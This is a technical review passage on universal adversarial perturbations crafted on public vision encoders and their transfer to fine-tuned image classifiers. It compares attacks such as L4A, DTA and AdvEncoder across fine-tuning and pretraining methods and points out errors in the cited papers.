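Ban and Dong found that varying the noise, rather than giving it all ImageNet's mean and standard deviation, raised the average error rate on fine-tuned models from 68.39% to 72.20% for ResNet-101 and from 69.50% to 77.80% for ResNet-50.

On ResNet-101, the best mixture of photos and noise beat noise alone by only 1.52 points, so noise alone must have reached about 70.7%, compared with about 67% for ImageNet photos alone. An attacker with the public weights hardly needs the pretraining data for this attack. This fits the algebra, in which the photos affect the search mainly through their average.

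### Results on ten tasks

Ban and Dong crafted their perturbations on ImageNet with a budget of 0.05 and tested them on models fine-tuned for ten datasets. Seven of the datasets are fine-grained (cars, pets, food, textures, aircraft, birds and house numbers), and the other three are CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10. The rates below are error rates under attack, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Encoder | Best earlier attack (%) | L4A, first layer (%) | L4A, two layers (%) | L4A with noise (%) |
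|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SimCLRv2 | 59.34 | 66.89 | 71.90 | 72.20 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 69.28 | 71.16 | 72.64 | 77.80 |
| ViT-base, MAE | 77.69 | 94.00 | 94.42 | 95.30 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo | 54.34 | 53.94 | 54.72 | 59.74 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 89.06 | 81.00 | 91.41 | 93.61 |

Two of these averages differ from the ones in Ban and Dong's main tables. For the first-layer attack on the SimCLRv2 ResNet-50, they print 66.89%, but the ten rates average 71.16%, the figure they give elsewhere. For the two-layer attack on ResNet-101, they print 67.10%, but the rates average 71.90%. With the corrected averages, adding the second layer gains 5.0 points on ResNet-101, where the misprint suggests almost no gain, and 1.5 points on ResNet-50, where the misprint suggests nearly six.

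L4A with noise beats the strongest earlier attack on every encoder, by 4.6 to 17.6 points. The plain first-layer attack loses to the strongest earlier attack on the MoCo and CLIP encoders. On both SimCLRv2 networks, the strongest earlier attack is UAPEPGD, a universal attack with momentum that pushes images across the decision boundaries of an ImageNet classifier. On the MAE and CLIP encoders, it is a version of FFF, which inflates the activations of every layer. On MoCo, it is UAP, the original universal perturbation.

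Most of the errors come from the attack. Ban and Dong report clean accuracies for the first three encoders, which average between 86% and 88%. Given these averages, L4A with noise turned at least 68% of the correct answers into errors on ResNet-101, 74% on ResNet-50 and 95% on the MAE transformer. As a control, Ban and Dong added 0.05 to every pixel, brightening the image uniformly. The error rates were 12.97%, 13.76% and 12.52%, about 0.2 points above those on clean images, which rules out brightness as the cause. Random noise of the same size would have been a stricter test, since a uniform change in brightness usually has little effect on networks.

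The way Ban and Dong chose the perturbations favours the attacker. They tested each attack after 1,000, 5,000, 30,000 and 60,000 steps and reported the best result. A real attacker without access to the downstream model would have to choose when to stop without knowing which number of steps worked best. They also ran each experiment only once, so small differences between the versions may be due to chance.

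The average for ResNet-101 hides large differences between tasks. Under L4A with noise, five of the ten tasks have error rates above 90%, while two have only 11.40% and 14.60%. On the task with 14.60%, UAPEPGD reached 61.65%, which shows that the fine-tuned model had a weakness L4A did not exploit.

The identity of these tasks is uncertain, because the column order is unreliable outside the MAE results too. The appendix repeats one ResNet-50 run with the rates for aircraft, birds and house numbers in a different order. In the CLIP results, the CIFAR100 column almost certainly contains the house-number results. Eight of the eleven attacks in that column have an error rate of exactly 80.41%, whereas the collapse level for CIFAR100 is 99%. A model that always answered "1" on the house-number test set would have that same 80.41% error rate, because 5,099 of the 26,032 images show that digit.

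Ban and Dong call STL10 the hardest dataset to attack, but their ResNet-101 table gives it an error rate of 90.05%, one of the highest in the row. A mislabelled column may also explain this contradiction. The averages do not depend on the column order.

The attack also survives fine-tuning for tasks that need much larger heads than classification. On an object detector built on a MoCo encoder, the version of L4A with noise lowered mean average precision, the usual score for detection, to 26.5, compared with 29.8 for the best earlier attack. On a segmentation model built on the MAE encoder, the most effective version of L4A lowered mIoU, the usual measure of how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, to 39.38, compared with 40.63 for the best earlier attack.

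Zheng and colleagues got a far stronger effect on the same segmentation dataset with a smaller budget. They also used Ban and Dong's method to attack a model built on an MAE encoder, and its score fell from 48.13 to 17.45. The two studies may have applied the perturbation to the large segmentation images differently, so the size of the drop for this task remains uncertain.

### Early and late layers

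Ban and Dong tested whether early layers are the best target by dividing each network into five parts and running the single-layer attack on each. On the fine-tuned models, the earlier the part they attacked, the higher the average error rate, whereas on ImageNet itself, attacks on the middle parts worked best. We would expect this difference if fine-tuning changes late features more than early ones.

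They also added the activations of the last three parts of ResNet-50 to the two-layer loss. This weakened the attack slightly at weights from 0.01 to 10, where the average error rate was between 71.48% and 72.25%, compared with 72.64% without these parts. A weight of 100 reduced the average to 62.44%, which was still higher than that of most earlier attacks on this encoder.

These experiments do not show that early layers transfer better because their weights change less. Inflating the first layer also disturbs the input of every later layer, which could damage a model even if fine-tuning had changed all layers equally. Zheng and colleagues ran Ban and Dong's attack against fully fine-tuned ViT-base models with different pretraining, at the smaller budget of 10/255. The average error rate was 94.74% with MAE pretraining, 34.39% with AugReg and 23.02% with DINO. On STL10 the DINO model's error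 rate was only 4.17%, including any images it would have misclassified without the attack. Stable early weights are therefore not enough for this attack to succeed, unless fine-tuning changes the first layer of the AugReg and DINO models far more than that of the MAE model.

A perturbation aimed at the middle of a network can survive changes to all the network's weights. Zheng and colleagues also tested NRDM, an attack that distorts the features of layer 8 of these 12-layer networks. After full fine-tuning, its average error rates were 93.60% for AugReg and 82.47% for DINO. These rates are high partly because NRDM computes a new perturbation for each image.

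The damage an attack does to the public encoder seems to predict transfer better than the depth of the attacked layer does. Zheng and colleagues attacked different layers of the three encoders and compared the resulting similarity between clean and attacked tokens with the success rate on models fully fine-tuned for CIFAR10. The lower the similarity, the more often the attack transferred, whichever layer it targeted. This agrees with the first-order formula, in which an attack with a larger original shift D can still transfer despite a larger error. Which layers are easiest to damage depends on the pretraining method.

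### How much gradient alignment explains

Ban and Dong offer another explanation for the success of L4A. A universal attack builds its perturbation from a long series of updates, each computed from different images. Ban and Dong define gradient alignment as the average cosine similarity between the updates from two images. If it is close to 1, all images move the perturbation in nearly the same direction. If it is close to 0, the updates are nearly perpendicular, and the updates from ImageNet images are a poor guide to the ones downstream images would give.

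For each image, UAP computes the shortest step across the nearest boundary of an ImageNet classifier, so the step differs from image to image. In the simplified linear case, the gradient for the first-layer attack is 2WᵀW(x + δ), and the δ term, 2WᵀWδ, is the same for every image. Ban and Dong measured the alignment over 256 updates per attack. Their results for ResNet-101 are below. DR and SSP are two other attacks on features, and the suffixes of FFF denote three variants.

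| Attack | Gradient alignment | Error on ImageNet (%) | Average error on ten downstream tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAPEPGD | 0.0008 | 94.62 | 59.39 |
| UAP | 0.0018 | 88.14 | 43.86 |
| DR | 0.0165 | 41.06 | 42.62 |
| FFF-mean | 0.0194 | 48.37 | 44.22 |
| SSP | 0.0274 | 41.81 | 40.75 |
| FFF-no | 0.1221 | 38.64 | 48.55 |
| FFF-one | 0.1222 | 34.15 | 40.26 |
| L4A, first layer | 0.6125 | 37.44 | 66.95 |

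UAP causes a higher error rate than L4A on ImageNet (88.14% versus 37.44%) but a lower one on the downstream tasks (43.86% versus 66.95%). Ban and Dong conclude that high alignment "guarantees high cross-finetuning transferability".

In Ban and Dong's own results, alignment has practically no relationship with downstream error across the eight attacks (rank correlation −0.02). UAPEPGD has the lowest alignment but the second-highest downstream error, while FFF-one has the second-highest alignment and the lowest downstream error. The positive correlation that Ban and Dong describe comes from L4A alone.

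The results on the other two encoders do not support the theory either. On ResNet-50, the five earlier attacks with reported alignment nearly reverse the predicted order, since the two with the lowest alignment, UAPEPGD and UAP, transfer best. On the MAE transformer, L4A and SSP have almost the same alignment, 0.1386 and 0.1279, but downstream error rates of 94.00% and 53.40%. On that encoder L4A also reaches 94.15% on ImageNet, so the trade-off between ImageNet and downstream performance disappears.

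Ban and Dong also give a proof, but it covers much less than the claim. They show that, for a single convolution with random weights and random inputs, taking the previous update of δ into account never lowers the alignment of L4A. This compares L4A only with a version of itself that ignores the previous update, not with UAP or any other attack.

A more basic problem is that Ban and Dong compute every gradient on the pretrained encoder. Alignment between images can help explain why a perturbation made on ImageNet works on photos of cars, but it cannot show that the perturbation still works after fine-tuning changes the weights. That would require comparing how the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders respond to the same image and perturbation (the two Jacobian terms in the first-order formula), a comparison Ban and Dong do not report.

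Alignment is therefore a plausible reason why L4A needs so little information about the victim's images, but it explains little about survival after fine-tuning. A simpler possible reason for UAP's poor transfer is that it looks for the boundaries of an ImageNet classifier, which differ from the downstream model's. This can't be the whole explanation, because UAPEPGD uses the same kind of boundaries and transfers much better.

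### Longer fine-tuning

Longer fine-tuning can make a model more vulnerable to the attack, even as it moves the model further from the public weights. Ban and Dong measured accuracy on STL10 and Pets after each epoch, one full pass through the training data. On STL10, the model resisted the attack best at epoch 5, with 95.38% accuracy on clean images and 55.02% on attacked ones. By the time it converged at epoch 19, clean accuracy had risen by 1.63 points to about 97.0%, but accuracy under attack had fallen to 28.96%.

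The attack thus made at least 42% of the model's correct answers wrong at epoch 5 and at least 70% at epoch 19, so fourteen more epochs of training made the model more vulnerable. Stopping at epoch 5 would have lowered clean accuracy by 1.63 points and raised accuracy under attack by 26 points, but the developer would have to test the model against the attack during training to find that stopping point.

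These figures come from a single run, and Ban and Dong do not say which encoder they used. The final clean accuracy almost exactly matches that of their ResNet-50, but the final error rate under attack, 71.04%, does not appear in their results for that network, so the curve may come from a different perturbation.

The model may have become easier to fool in general, whether or not the attacker used the public weights. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found a similar curve with an attack that uses the fine-tuned model's own weights. They fine-tuned a ViT-base pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection of 14 million images, and attacked it repeatedly during training with a budget of only 1/255. On Caltech256, a dataset with 256 object classes, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% near training step 400, then fell to about 10%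 at convergence. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within the first 1,000 steps.

Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the new, randomly initialised weights, which must first be trained to use the pretrained features. They think the model later gains its last points of accuracy from details that predict the class well but change easily under attack. This could also make an STL10 model more sensitive to a perturbation crafted on the public encoder, even as its weights move away from that encoder. Applying a perturbation crafted on an unrelated encoder at both epochs could show whether the model is fragile in general or inherits its weakness from the public encoder. If accuracy under that attack fell just as steeply, the public weights would not be the reason for the decline.

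The decline also depends on the task. Li and colleagues found that robustness on CIFAR10 stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last two points. Robustness on Caltech256 and on datasets of bird species and dog breeds dropped sharply near the end of training. They attribute the stability on CIFAR10 to the presence of all its classes in the encoder's pretraining data. STL10 has nearly the same classes, yet accuracy under Ban and Dong's attack fell by almost half while clean accuracy gained its last 1.63 points. The two studies used different budgets and attacks, and probably different encoders, but the overlap in classes evidently did not keep the STL10 model robust.

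## Fine-tuning methods compared

A developer's choice of fine-tuning method determines which of the public weights can change. Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest test of how this affects transfer, using three attacks on models adapted by full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer. Under every attack, the LoRA and AdaptFormer models made more errors on average than the fully fine-tuned ones. The difference was about 2 points for the strongest attack and 12 to 16 points for the weakest.

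### The Downstream Transfer Attack

The strongest of the three attacks is the paper's own Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA), which combines projected gradient descent with a procedure for choosing which layers to attack.

For an image x and its attacked version x′, DTA measures the average token cosine similarity at layer k:

L_k(x, x′) = (1/T) · Σ_t cos( f^k_θ(x)_t , f^k_θ(x′)_t ),

where f^k_θ(x)_t is token t of the layer's output and T is the number of tokens. A simpler measure would join all 197 tokens into one vector of 151,296 numbers and take a single cosine. Zheng and colleagues avoided this because cosines between such long vectors tend toward the same value. Averaging over tokens also gives every token the same weight. Suppose a layer outputs one token of length 10 and one of length 1, and an attack reverses the short token but leaves the long one alone. The average token similarity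 falls from 1 to 0, while the single cosine falls only to 99/101, or 0.98. In practice the choice matters little, since the averaged version did only slightly better in most of their tests.

For each image, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image and take 3 steps against the first layer alone.
2. Measure the similarity that remains at that layer. If it is below a threshold γ, set to 0.25, keep the attacked image and stop.
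3. Otherwise, start again from fresh noise and lower the sum of the similarities at all layers from a third of the way up to the last. In a 12-layer network, these are layers 4 to 12.
4. Rank these nine layers by their remaining similarity and select the four with the lowest values.
5. Start from fresh noise once more and attack only those four layers, for 20 steps.

The first layer comes first because simple visual features are the most likely to carry over to a new task. The ranking in step 4 relies on the finding that the fine-tuned model makes more errors when similarity on the public encoder is lower. Attacking the nine layers one at a time would give a similar ranking but take about nine times as long.

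The threshold γ controls how often the attack accepts the first layer, which would range from almost never at γ = 0 to almost always at γ = 1. Zheng and colleagues found that the success rate peaked at about 0.2, so both stages contribute. They tuned all three attacks and reported the best results, but a real attacker could not do this tuning without access to the victim model.

### Results on ninety models

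The comparison covers 90 models, one for each combination of three pretraining methods (AugReg, MAE and DINO), three fine-tuning methods and ten datasets. All are ViT-base networks, and the perturbation budget is 10/255. Zheng and colleagues attacked them with DTA, the sample-wise attack NRDM, and Ban and Dong's universal perturbation. The table gives the published error rates, followed by the share of correct answers that the attack must have turned into wrong ones, calculated from the average accuracies.

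| Attack and measure | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | AdaptFormer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA, error rate | 93.11 | 95.22 | 95.32 |
| DTA, correct answers broken | 92.0 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| NRDM, error rate | 82.49 | 85.81 | 92.53 |
| NRDM, correct answers broken | 79.6 | 83.5 | 91.1 |
| Universal, error rate | 50.72 | 63.22 | 66.50 |
| Universal, correct answers broken | 42.6 | 57.1 | 60.1 |

The LoRA and fully fine-tuned models both average 85.8% clean accuracy, so clean accuracy doesn't explain the gap between them. The AdaptFormer models average 83.9%, so the attacks don't cause all of their higher error rate, but the gap remains after correcting for this.

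DTA's results are of little use for comparing the fine-tuning methods, since most of its error rates are close to the collapse level. Its average gap of two points between full fine-tuning and LoRA comes almost entirely from two of the thirty pairs of models. Both pairs use DINO encoders, and with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the error rate rises from 37.09% to 78.00% on house numbers and from 74.82% to 90.31% on CIFAR10. Without these two pairs, the average gap is about a quarter of a point. If we leave out the same two tasks when comparing AdaptFormer with full fine-tuning, the fully fine-tuned models make slightly more errors.

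The weaker attacks leave more room for differences. The next table shows the share of correct answers they broke, separately for each encoder.

| Attack and encoder | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | AdaptFormer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, DINO | 12.8 | 40.9 | 48.8 |
| Universal, AugReg | 24.3 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Universal, MAE | 93.6 | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| NRDM, DINO | 80.2 | 90.1 | 93.6 |
| NRDM, AugReg | 92.6 | 91.7 | 91.0 |
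| NRDM, MAE | 65.3 | 68.8 | 88.7 |

The universal perturbation gives the clearest evidence. On MAE encoders, its effect is at the collapse level with every fine-tuning method. On the other two encoders, it broke a larger share of correct answers with AdaptFormer than with full fine-tuning on all twenty tasks, and a larger share with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on nineteen. The exception was texture recognition with the AugReg encoder, where the share was 34.2% with LoRA and 39.2% with full fine-tuning.

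The gap varies widely. For the DINO encoder, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA raises the universal attack's error rate by 82 points on house numbers, 52 on CIFAR10 and 42 on CIFAR100, but by only about 4 on STL10 and 5 on both pets and textures. The first three datasets consist of 32-by-32-pixel images enlarged to fit the encoder, so they contain little fine detail. Full fine-tuning on such images may make the early layers insensitive to fine patterns, while LoRA does not change the layer that first processes the pixels. The AugReg results fit this explanation only partly, because the gap is 55 points on house numbers but less than 2 on CIFAR100.

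The order can also reverse under NRDM. Against MAE models trained to recognise cars, NRDM turned 77% of correct answers into errors after full fine-tuning, but only 61% after LoRA. For AugReg, the fully fine-tuned models made slightly more errors on average than the AdaptFormer models under both NRDM and DTA, but the whole difference comes from the house-number task.

In another test, using an encoder pretrained to resist attacks kept all the error rates under attack far below the collapse level. The LoRA models were about as accurate on clean inputs as the fully fine-tuned models, but their error rate under attack was almost ten points higher.

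### Do frozen weights preserve the weakness?

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to the frozen weights. LoRA and AdaptFormer leave all the pretrained weights unchanged, so the downstream model should inherit more of the encoder's weakness. Zhou and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that attacks on public encoders succeed because the weights change little during fine-tuning.

The algebra of LoRA shows how this could work. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where A and B are thin matrices. If the perturbation changes the matrix's input by d, the output changes by

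(W + BA)·d = W·d + B·(A·d).

The first term is the distortion that the attacker computed on the public encoder. The second can cancel it only if d has a component along the rows of A. With a rank of 8, these rows span at most 8 of the 768 directions, so a random d would have about 1% of its squared length in that span. Full fine-tuning can change the response in all 768 directions. Like the low-rank update, AdaptFormer's parallel modules add to the original response without replacing it.

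But a real perturbation is not random, and training may update the model along the directions that matter most for the task. Small changes also accumulate over twelve layers. The algebra therefore makes it plausible, but not certain, that LoRA preserves more of an attack.

Zheng and colleagues tested the idea by comparing the layer 8 features of the pretrained and fine-tuned models on clean and attacked images. The features of the LoRA and AdaptFormer models stayed closer to those of the pretrained encoder than the features of the fully fine-tuned models did. The pretrained and fine-tuned features were also more alike on attacked images than on clean ones.

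To see what this implies, let D be the feature shift that an attack causes in the public encoder and D′ the shift in the fine-tuned one. Then

D′ − D = [f_θ′(x′) − f_θ(x′)] − [f_θ′(x) − f_θ(x)].

The first bracket is the difference between the encoders on the attacked image, and the second is their difference on the clean image. If both are small, D′ must be close to D, and the attack survives. The measurements therefore support the explanation, although cosine similarity compares only the directions of the features, not their lengths.

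These results do not rule out that LoRA and AdaptFormer models are more fragile in general. Zheng and colleagues did not report error rates under random noise or under perturbations crafted on an unrelated encoder. If these also caused more errors in the LoRA models, part of the gap would not come from the public weights. Varying the rank of LoRA would also be useful, since a higher rank lets the model move further from the encoder and should reduce transfer if closeness to the encoder is the cause.

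LoRA and AdaptFormer both freeze the whole encoder, so frozen weights also can't explain the differences between them. On MAE encoders, NRDM turned 68.8% of correct answers into wrong ones with LoRA and 88.7% with AdaptFormer, a much larger gap than the one between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Where the new parameters are placed and how strongly training uses them must also matter.

Two findings on linear heads agree with the explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained only the head to resist attacks on a traffic-sign task, but two attacks, AdvEncoder and Ban and Dong's, still changed more than half of the predictions on average. The head could not undo the distortion from the frozen encoder. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) found that when the encoder was already robust, linear probing preserved much more of that robustness than other standard fine-tuning methods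 did. The paper attributes this to the unchanged features. Keeping the features unchanged should also preserve the encoder's weaknesses.

### Linear probing and full fine-tuning

Linear probing is the extreme case of freezing, since it leaves the features exactly as the attacker computed them. If the explanation is right, linear probes should be the easiest models to attack, unless their heads have larger margins. Zheng and colleagues did not include linear probes. A limited search found no study that reports success rates for the same attack on both linear probes and fully fine-tuned copies of the same encoder over a range of tasks.

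In the ants-and-bees test by Wang and colleagues, the attack succeeded about equally often in both cases. However, the test covers only one task, and training had barely changed the weights.

Zhou and colleagues came close to a broader comparison in 2023, when they tested full fine-tuning as a possible defence against AdvEncoder. They fine-tuned whole MoCo v2+ encoders on ten classes each from CIFAR10, STL10, GTSRB (a set of traffic signs) and ImageNet. They concluded that the attack still performed very well, but showed the results only in charts. In their main experiments, with CIFAR10 as the attacker's data, AdvEncoder's success rate against the ImageNet-pretrained MoCo v2+ encoder ranged from 53.22% on STL10 to 82.33% on CIFAR10. They gave no matching figures for full fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the attack's effect was lost. They also describe the defence as fine-tuning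 on a small amount of data, which may have left the weights close to their original values.

Evidence on nearly frozen encoders comes from satellite and aerial imagery, where developers often retrain only the last layer or two. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) attacked four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to two land-use datasets, UCM (21 classes) and AID (30 classes). They retrained only the last layer of the two ResNets, which amounts to linear probing, and the last three layers of the two VGG networks.

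Their attack, Adversarial Neuron Manipulation, searches for a perturbation that raises chosen features of the public encoder to a set value. It minimises

E[ (t − φ(x + δ))² ],

where φ is the value of one feature, t is the target for it and the average runs over 5,000 ImageNet images. The strongest version uses 12 features. Starting from one feature, it repeatedly adds the one that shares the most information with those already selected, estimated from how the features vary together.

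The target must be high but not extreme. In a test with one ResNet50 feature, a target equal to the feature's average on clean images left the downstream model with 86.48% accuracy. A target ten standard deviations above the average reduced accuracy to 5.33%, but a target of 5,000 reduced it only to 18.38%. Bai and colleagues chose both the target and the number of features by testing on downstream models, which gave the attack an advantage an outsider would not have.

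The next table shows the results of the 12-feature attack.

| Network | Layers retrained | UCM accuracy, clean / attacked (%) | AID accuracy, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | last 1 | 93.24 / 11.49 | 89.66 / 5.42 |
| ResNet50 | last 1 | 94.48 / 14.35 | 90.44 / 6.82 |
| VGG11 | last 3 | 90.76 / 28.28 | 89.80 / 16.14 |
| VGG19 | last 3 | 91.33 / 16.84 | 87.40 / 8.93 |

The average drop is 80.0 points on AID and 74.7 on UCM. The paper gives 75.96 for UCM because of a subtraction error for VGG19. These drops are large for universal perturbations, but the budget of 16/255 is 60% larger than the one Zheng and colleagues used.

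The VGG networks were somewhat more robust than the ResNets, as we would expect if retraining more layers removed part of the weakness. However, VGG11 and VGG19 differ by 11 points on UCM even though both had three layers retrained, so network design also matters.

The VGG results also show that the number of frozen weights is a poor measure of how much an attack can transfer. In the standard design, the last three layers hold over 85% of the weights in VGG19 and over 90% in VGG11. Bai and colleagues retrained all three layers, yet the attack still turned 69% to 90% of the correct answers into wrong ones. The convolutional layers, which turn pixels into features, stayed frozen, and the perturbation passes through them before it reaches any retrained weight.

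Bai and colleagues showed that a universal perturbation can defeat models with frozen feature layers. They did not fully fine-tune any of these networks, so their study does not measure how much protection full fine-tuning would have given.

### Attacks on the fine-tuned model itself

Li and colleagues compared seven fine-tuning methods, including linear probing and full fine-tuning. Their attacker computes each perturbation on the fine-tuned model itself, using 15 steps of projected gradient descent, and they left attacks without access to the model's weights for future work. Their results therefore show how easily an attacker with full knowledge of each model can fool it, but not how well an attack transfers from the public encoder.

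The experiments covered full fine-tuning, linear probing, LoRA and four other parameter-efficient methods. BitFit trains only the bias terms. Adapter inserts small trainable modules between layers, and Compacter is a version of Adapter with fewer parameters. (IA)³ learns factors that scale the activations.

For each method, Li and colleagues recorded clean accuracy and accuracy under attack throughout training. They kept the points that no other point beat on both measures and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better combination of accuracy and robustness. A model with only one such point, at 90% clean accuracy and 10% accuracy under attack, would have an area of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

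| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LoRA | BitFit | Adapter | Compacter | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Caltech256 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Birds (CUB200) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Dogs | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

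BitFit scores highest on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and Compacter scores highest on Caltech256, birds and dogs. Linear probing scores lowest on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and dogs, and Adapter scores lowest on Caltech256 and birds. The paper's text instead names linear probing and full fine-tuning as the weakest methods on birds. The text also lists Compacter as 57.5% above the average on Caltech256 and 24% above it on dogs, but according to the scores, these two figures are swapped.

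Li and colleagues offer a simple model of why training more weights could make a network less robust. In this model, an image has d features that are each weakly related to its class, with an average of η or −η depending on the class and a variance of 1. The pretrained classifier gives each feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to the weights of k features. They calculate that 99% accuracy requires

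η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d).

By this calculation, full fine-tuning (k = d) would let the model use features that are more weakly related to the class, which are considered easier to attack. But the calculation treats the old and new contributions of a feature as independent, although both are multiples of the same number. When k = d, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which can't change any answer, so the correct condition is η ≥ 2.33/√d, the same as without fine-tuning. The theoretical model therefore gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be less robust, though this error doesn't affect the measured differences between the methods.

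Even a reliable ranking of this kind may not match the ranking for transferred attacks. In the earlier example, an encoder has two input pixels and one feature with weights (3, −1), and the perturbation (0.05, −0.05) shifts the feature by 0.20. If a victim keeps these weights, its feature shifts by the same amount, which is the largest shift possible within a budget of 0.05. If fine-tuning changes a second victim's weights to (3, 3), the same perturbation shifts its feature by 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. An attacker who knew the new weights could use (0.05, 0.05) and shift the feature by 0.30. The second victim is therefore more vulnerable than the first to a direct attack, but the transferred attack has no effect on it.

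More generally, let g be the public encoder's slopes with respect to the pixels and g′ the victim's. In this linear case, an attack with budget ε shifts the victim's feature by

- ε · Σ |g′_i| if the attacker knows the victim's weights,
- ε · Σ g′_i · sign(g_i) if the attacker knows only the public ones.

The first sum depends only on how sensitive the victim is. The second also depends on how often the victim's slopes have the same sign as the public encoder's. A fine-tuning method that makes a model less sensitive can still make it easier to attack by transfer if it keeps the model's slopes more similar to the public encoder's.

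The first sum is never smaller than the second, so a model that resists every attack on itself within a budget also resists every transferred attack within that budget. This guarantee gives no protection at the budgets used in transfer studies. Most of Li and colleagues' Caltech256 models ended training with about 10% accuracy under attacks with a tenth of the budget Zheng and colleagues used.

A mismatch can also arise because the area reflects all of training, while a transferred attack targets only the finished model. A method can score well because its models were briefly robust early on, even if they had lost that robustness by the end.

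LoRA and full fine-tuning rank differently in the two studies. On CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and birds, the three datasets used in both, Li and colleagues give LoRA the higher robustness score, but Zheng and colleagues found that Ban and Dong's perturbation caused more errors in LoRA models than in fully fine-tuned ones. One of the encoders Zheng and colleagues tested, AugReg, is a ViT-base pretrained with labels, like the encoder of Li and colleagues. With AugReg, the error rate was 19.71% for full fine-tuning and 30.47% for LoRA on CIFAR10, 42.06% and 43.87% on CIFAR100, and 37.22% and 55.03% on birds.

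## Pretraining methods compared

The choice of encoder can matter more than the choice of fine-tuning method. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, Ban and Dong's universal attack turned nearly all of the MAE models' correct answers into wrong ones under every fine-tuning method, but on average fewer than half of the DINO models' correct answers. The two encoders had the same architecture and pretraining images, so the difference must come from how their developers trained them.

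### What each method trains for

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR and MoCo make two altered copies, or views, of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring it. They train the encoder to give both views similar features and to push the features of other images away. Negative-free methods such as BYOL and ReSSL also match two views but do not push other images away. Clustering methods such as SwAV and DeepCluster v2 sort images into groups and train the encoder to put both views in the same group. Redundancy-reduction methods such as Barlow Twins and VICReg make each feature agree across the two views and make different features carry different information.

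MAE uses masked reconstruction, which hides patches of the image and trains an encoder and a decoder to fill them in. Supervised methods such as AugReg train the encoder to predict labels. SupCon combines supervision with a contrastive loss, using labels to decide which images belong together.

The boundaries between these families are loose. Zhou and colleagues (2023) list DINO as a clustering method, while Zheng and colleagues call it contrastive. DINO trains one network to reproduce another network's output for a different view of the same image, so neither label fits it perfectly.

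The training goal could affect which layers are easiest to attack. An encoder that learns to match views has to ignore changes in colour and cropping, so its later layers may also suppress some of the disturbance an attack causes in the first layer. An MAE encoder has to preserve local detail for the decoder, so an early disturbance is more likely to reach the output. Zheng and colleagues similarly conjecture that reconstruction makes the shallow features fundamental, while DINO and AugReg rely more on how deep features cluster. But the training loss applies to the whole network's output and does not determine which layers become sensitive.

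### Fourteen encoders with one architecture

Zhou and colleagues used their universal attack, AdvEncoder, on fourteen kinds of ResNet18 encoders. They used one set pretrained on CIFAR10 and another on ImageNet, and kept both frozen. The table gives the average success rate over four downstream tasks, with the attacker's images taken from either CIFAR10 or ImageNet. The last column is for the visible patch.

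| Method | Family | Perturbation, CIFAR10 encoders (%) | Perturbation, ImageNet encoders (%) | Patch, CIFAR10 encoders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | contrastive | 66.74 | 73.26 | 93.62 |
| MoCo v2+ | contrastive | 61.02 | 72.61 | 91.13 |
| MoCo v3 | contrastive | 72.70 | 69.45 | 90.78 |
| NNCLR | contrastive, using similar images | 84.65 | 70.17 | 82.28 |
| SupCon | contrastive, with labels | 88.35 | 66.88 | 81.89 |
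| BYOL | negative-free | 84.32 | 76.05 | 89.99 |
| ReSSL | negative-free | 80.81 | 78.82 | 81.31 |
| SwAV | clustering | 70.36 | 73.90 | 92.72 |
| DeepCluster v2 | clustering | 83.55 | 68.49 | 93.69 |
| DINO | clustering | 82.04 | 73.12 | 86.35 |
| Barlow Twins | redundancy reduction | 83.26 | 73.44 | 90.93 |
| VICReg | redundancy reduction | 85.24 | 74.34 | 87.67 |
| VIbCReg | redundancy reduction | 82.72 | 76.38 | 77.67 |
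| W-MSE | redundancy reduction | 75.39 | 83.02 | 89.52 |

SupCon is the most vulnerable of the CIFAR10 encoders and the least vulnerable of the ImageNet encoders. W-MSE moves from tenth most vulnerable on CIFAR10 to most vulnerable on ImageNet. Across all fourteen methods, the rank correlation between the two datasets is −0.17, so a method's vulnerability with one pretraining dataset barely predicts its vulnerability with the other. The training loss alone therefore cannot determine the ranking.

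Zhou and colleagues conclude that MoCo and SimCLR are more robust and that BYOL, NNCLR and SupCon are weaker. This fits the CIFAR10 encoders well, where SimCLR and the two MoCo versions average 66.8%, compared with 81.9% for the other eleven methods. With ImageNet pretraining, the gap shrinks to about two percentage points, and NNCLR and SupCon are among the four least vulnerable encoders.

The ranking also depends on the attack. Among CIFAR10 encoders, SimCLR and MoCo v2+ have the lowest rates for the perturbation but two of the four highest for the patch. The patch rates for ImageNet encoders all lie between 91% and 95%, around the collapse level, so they give no basis for ranking the methods.

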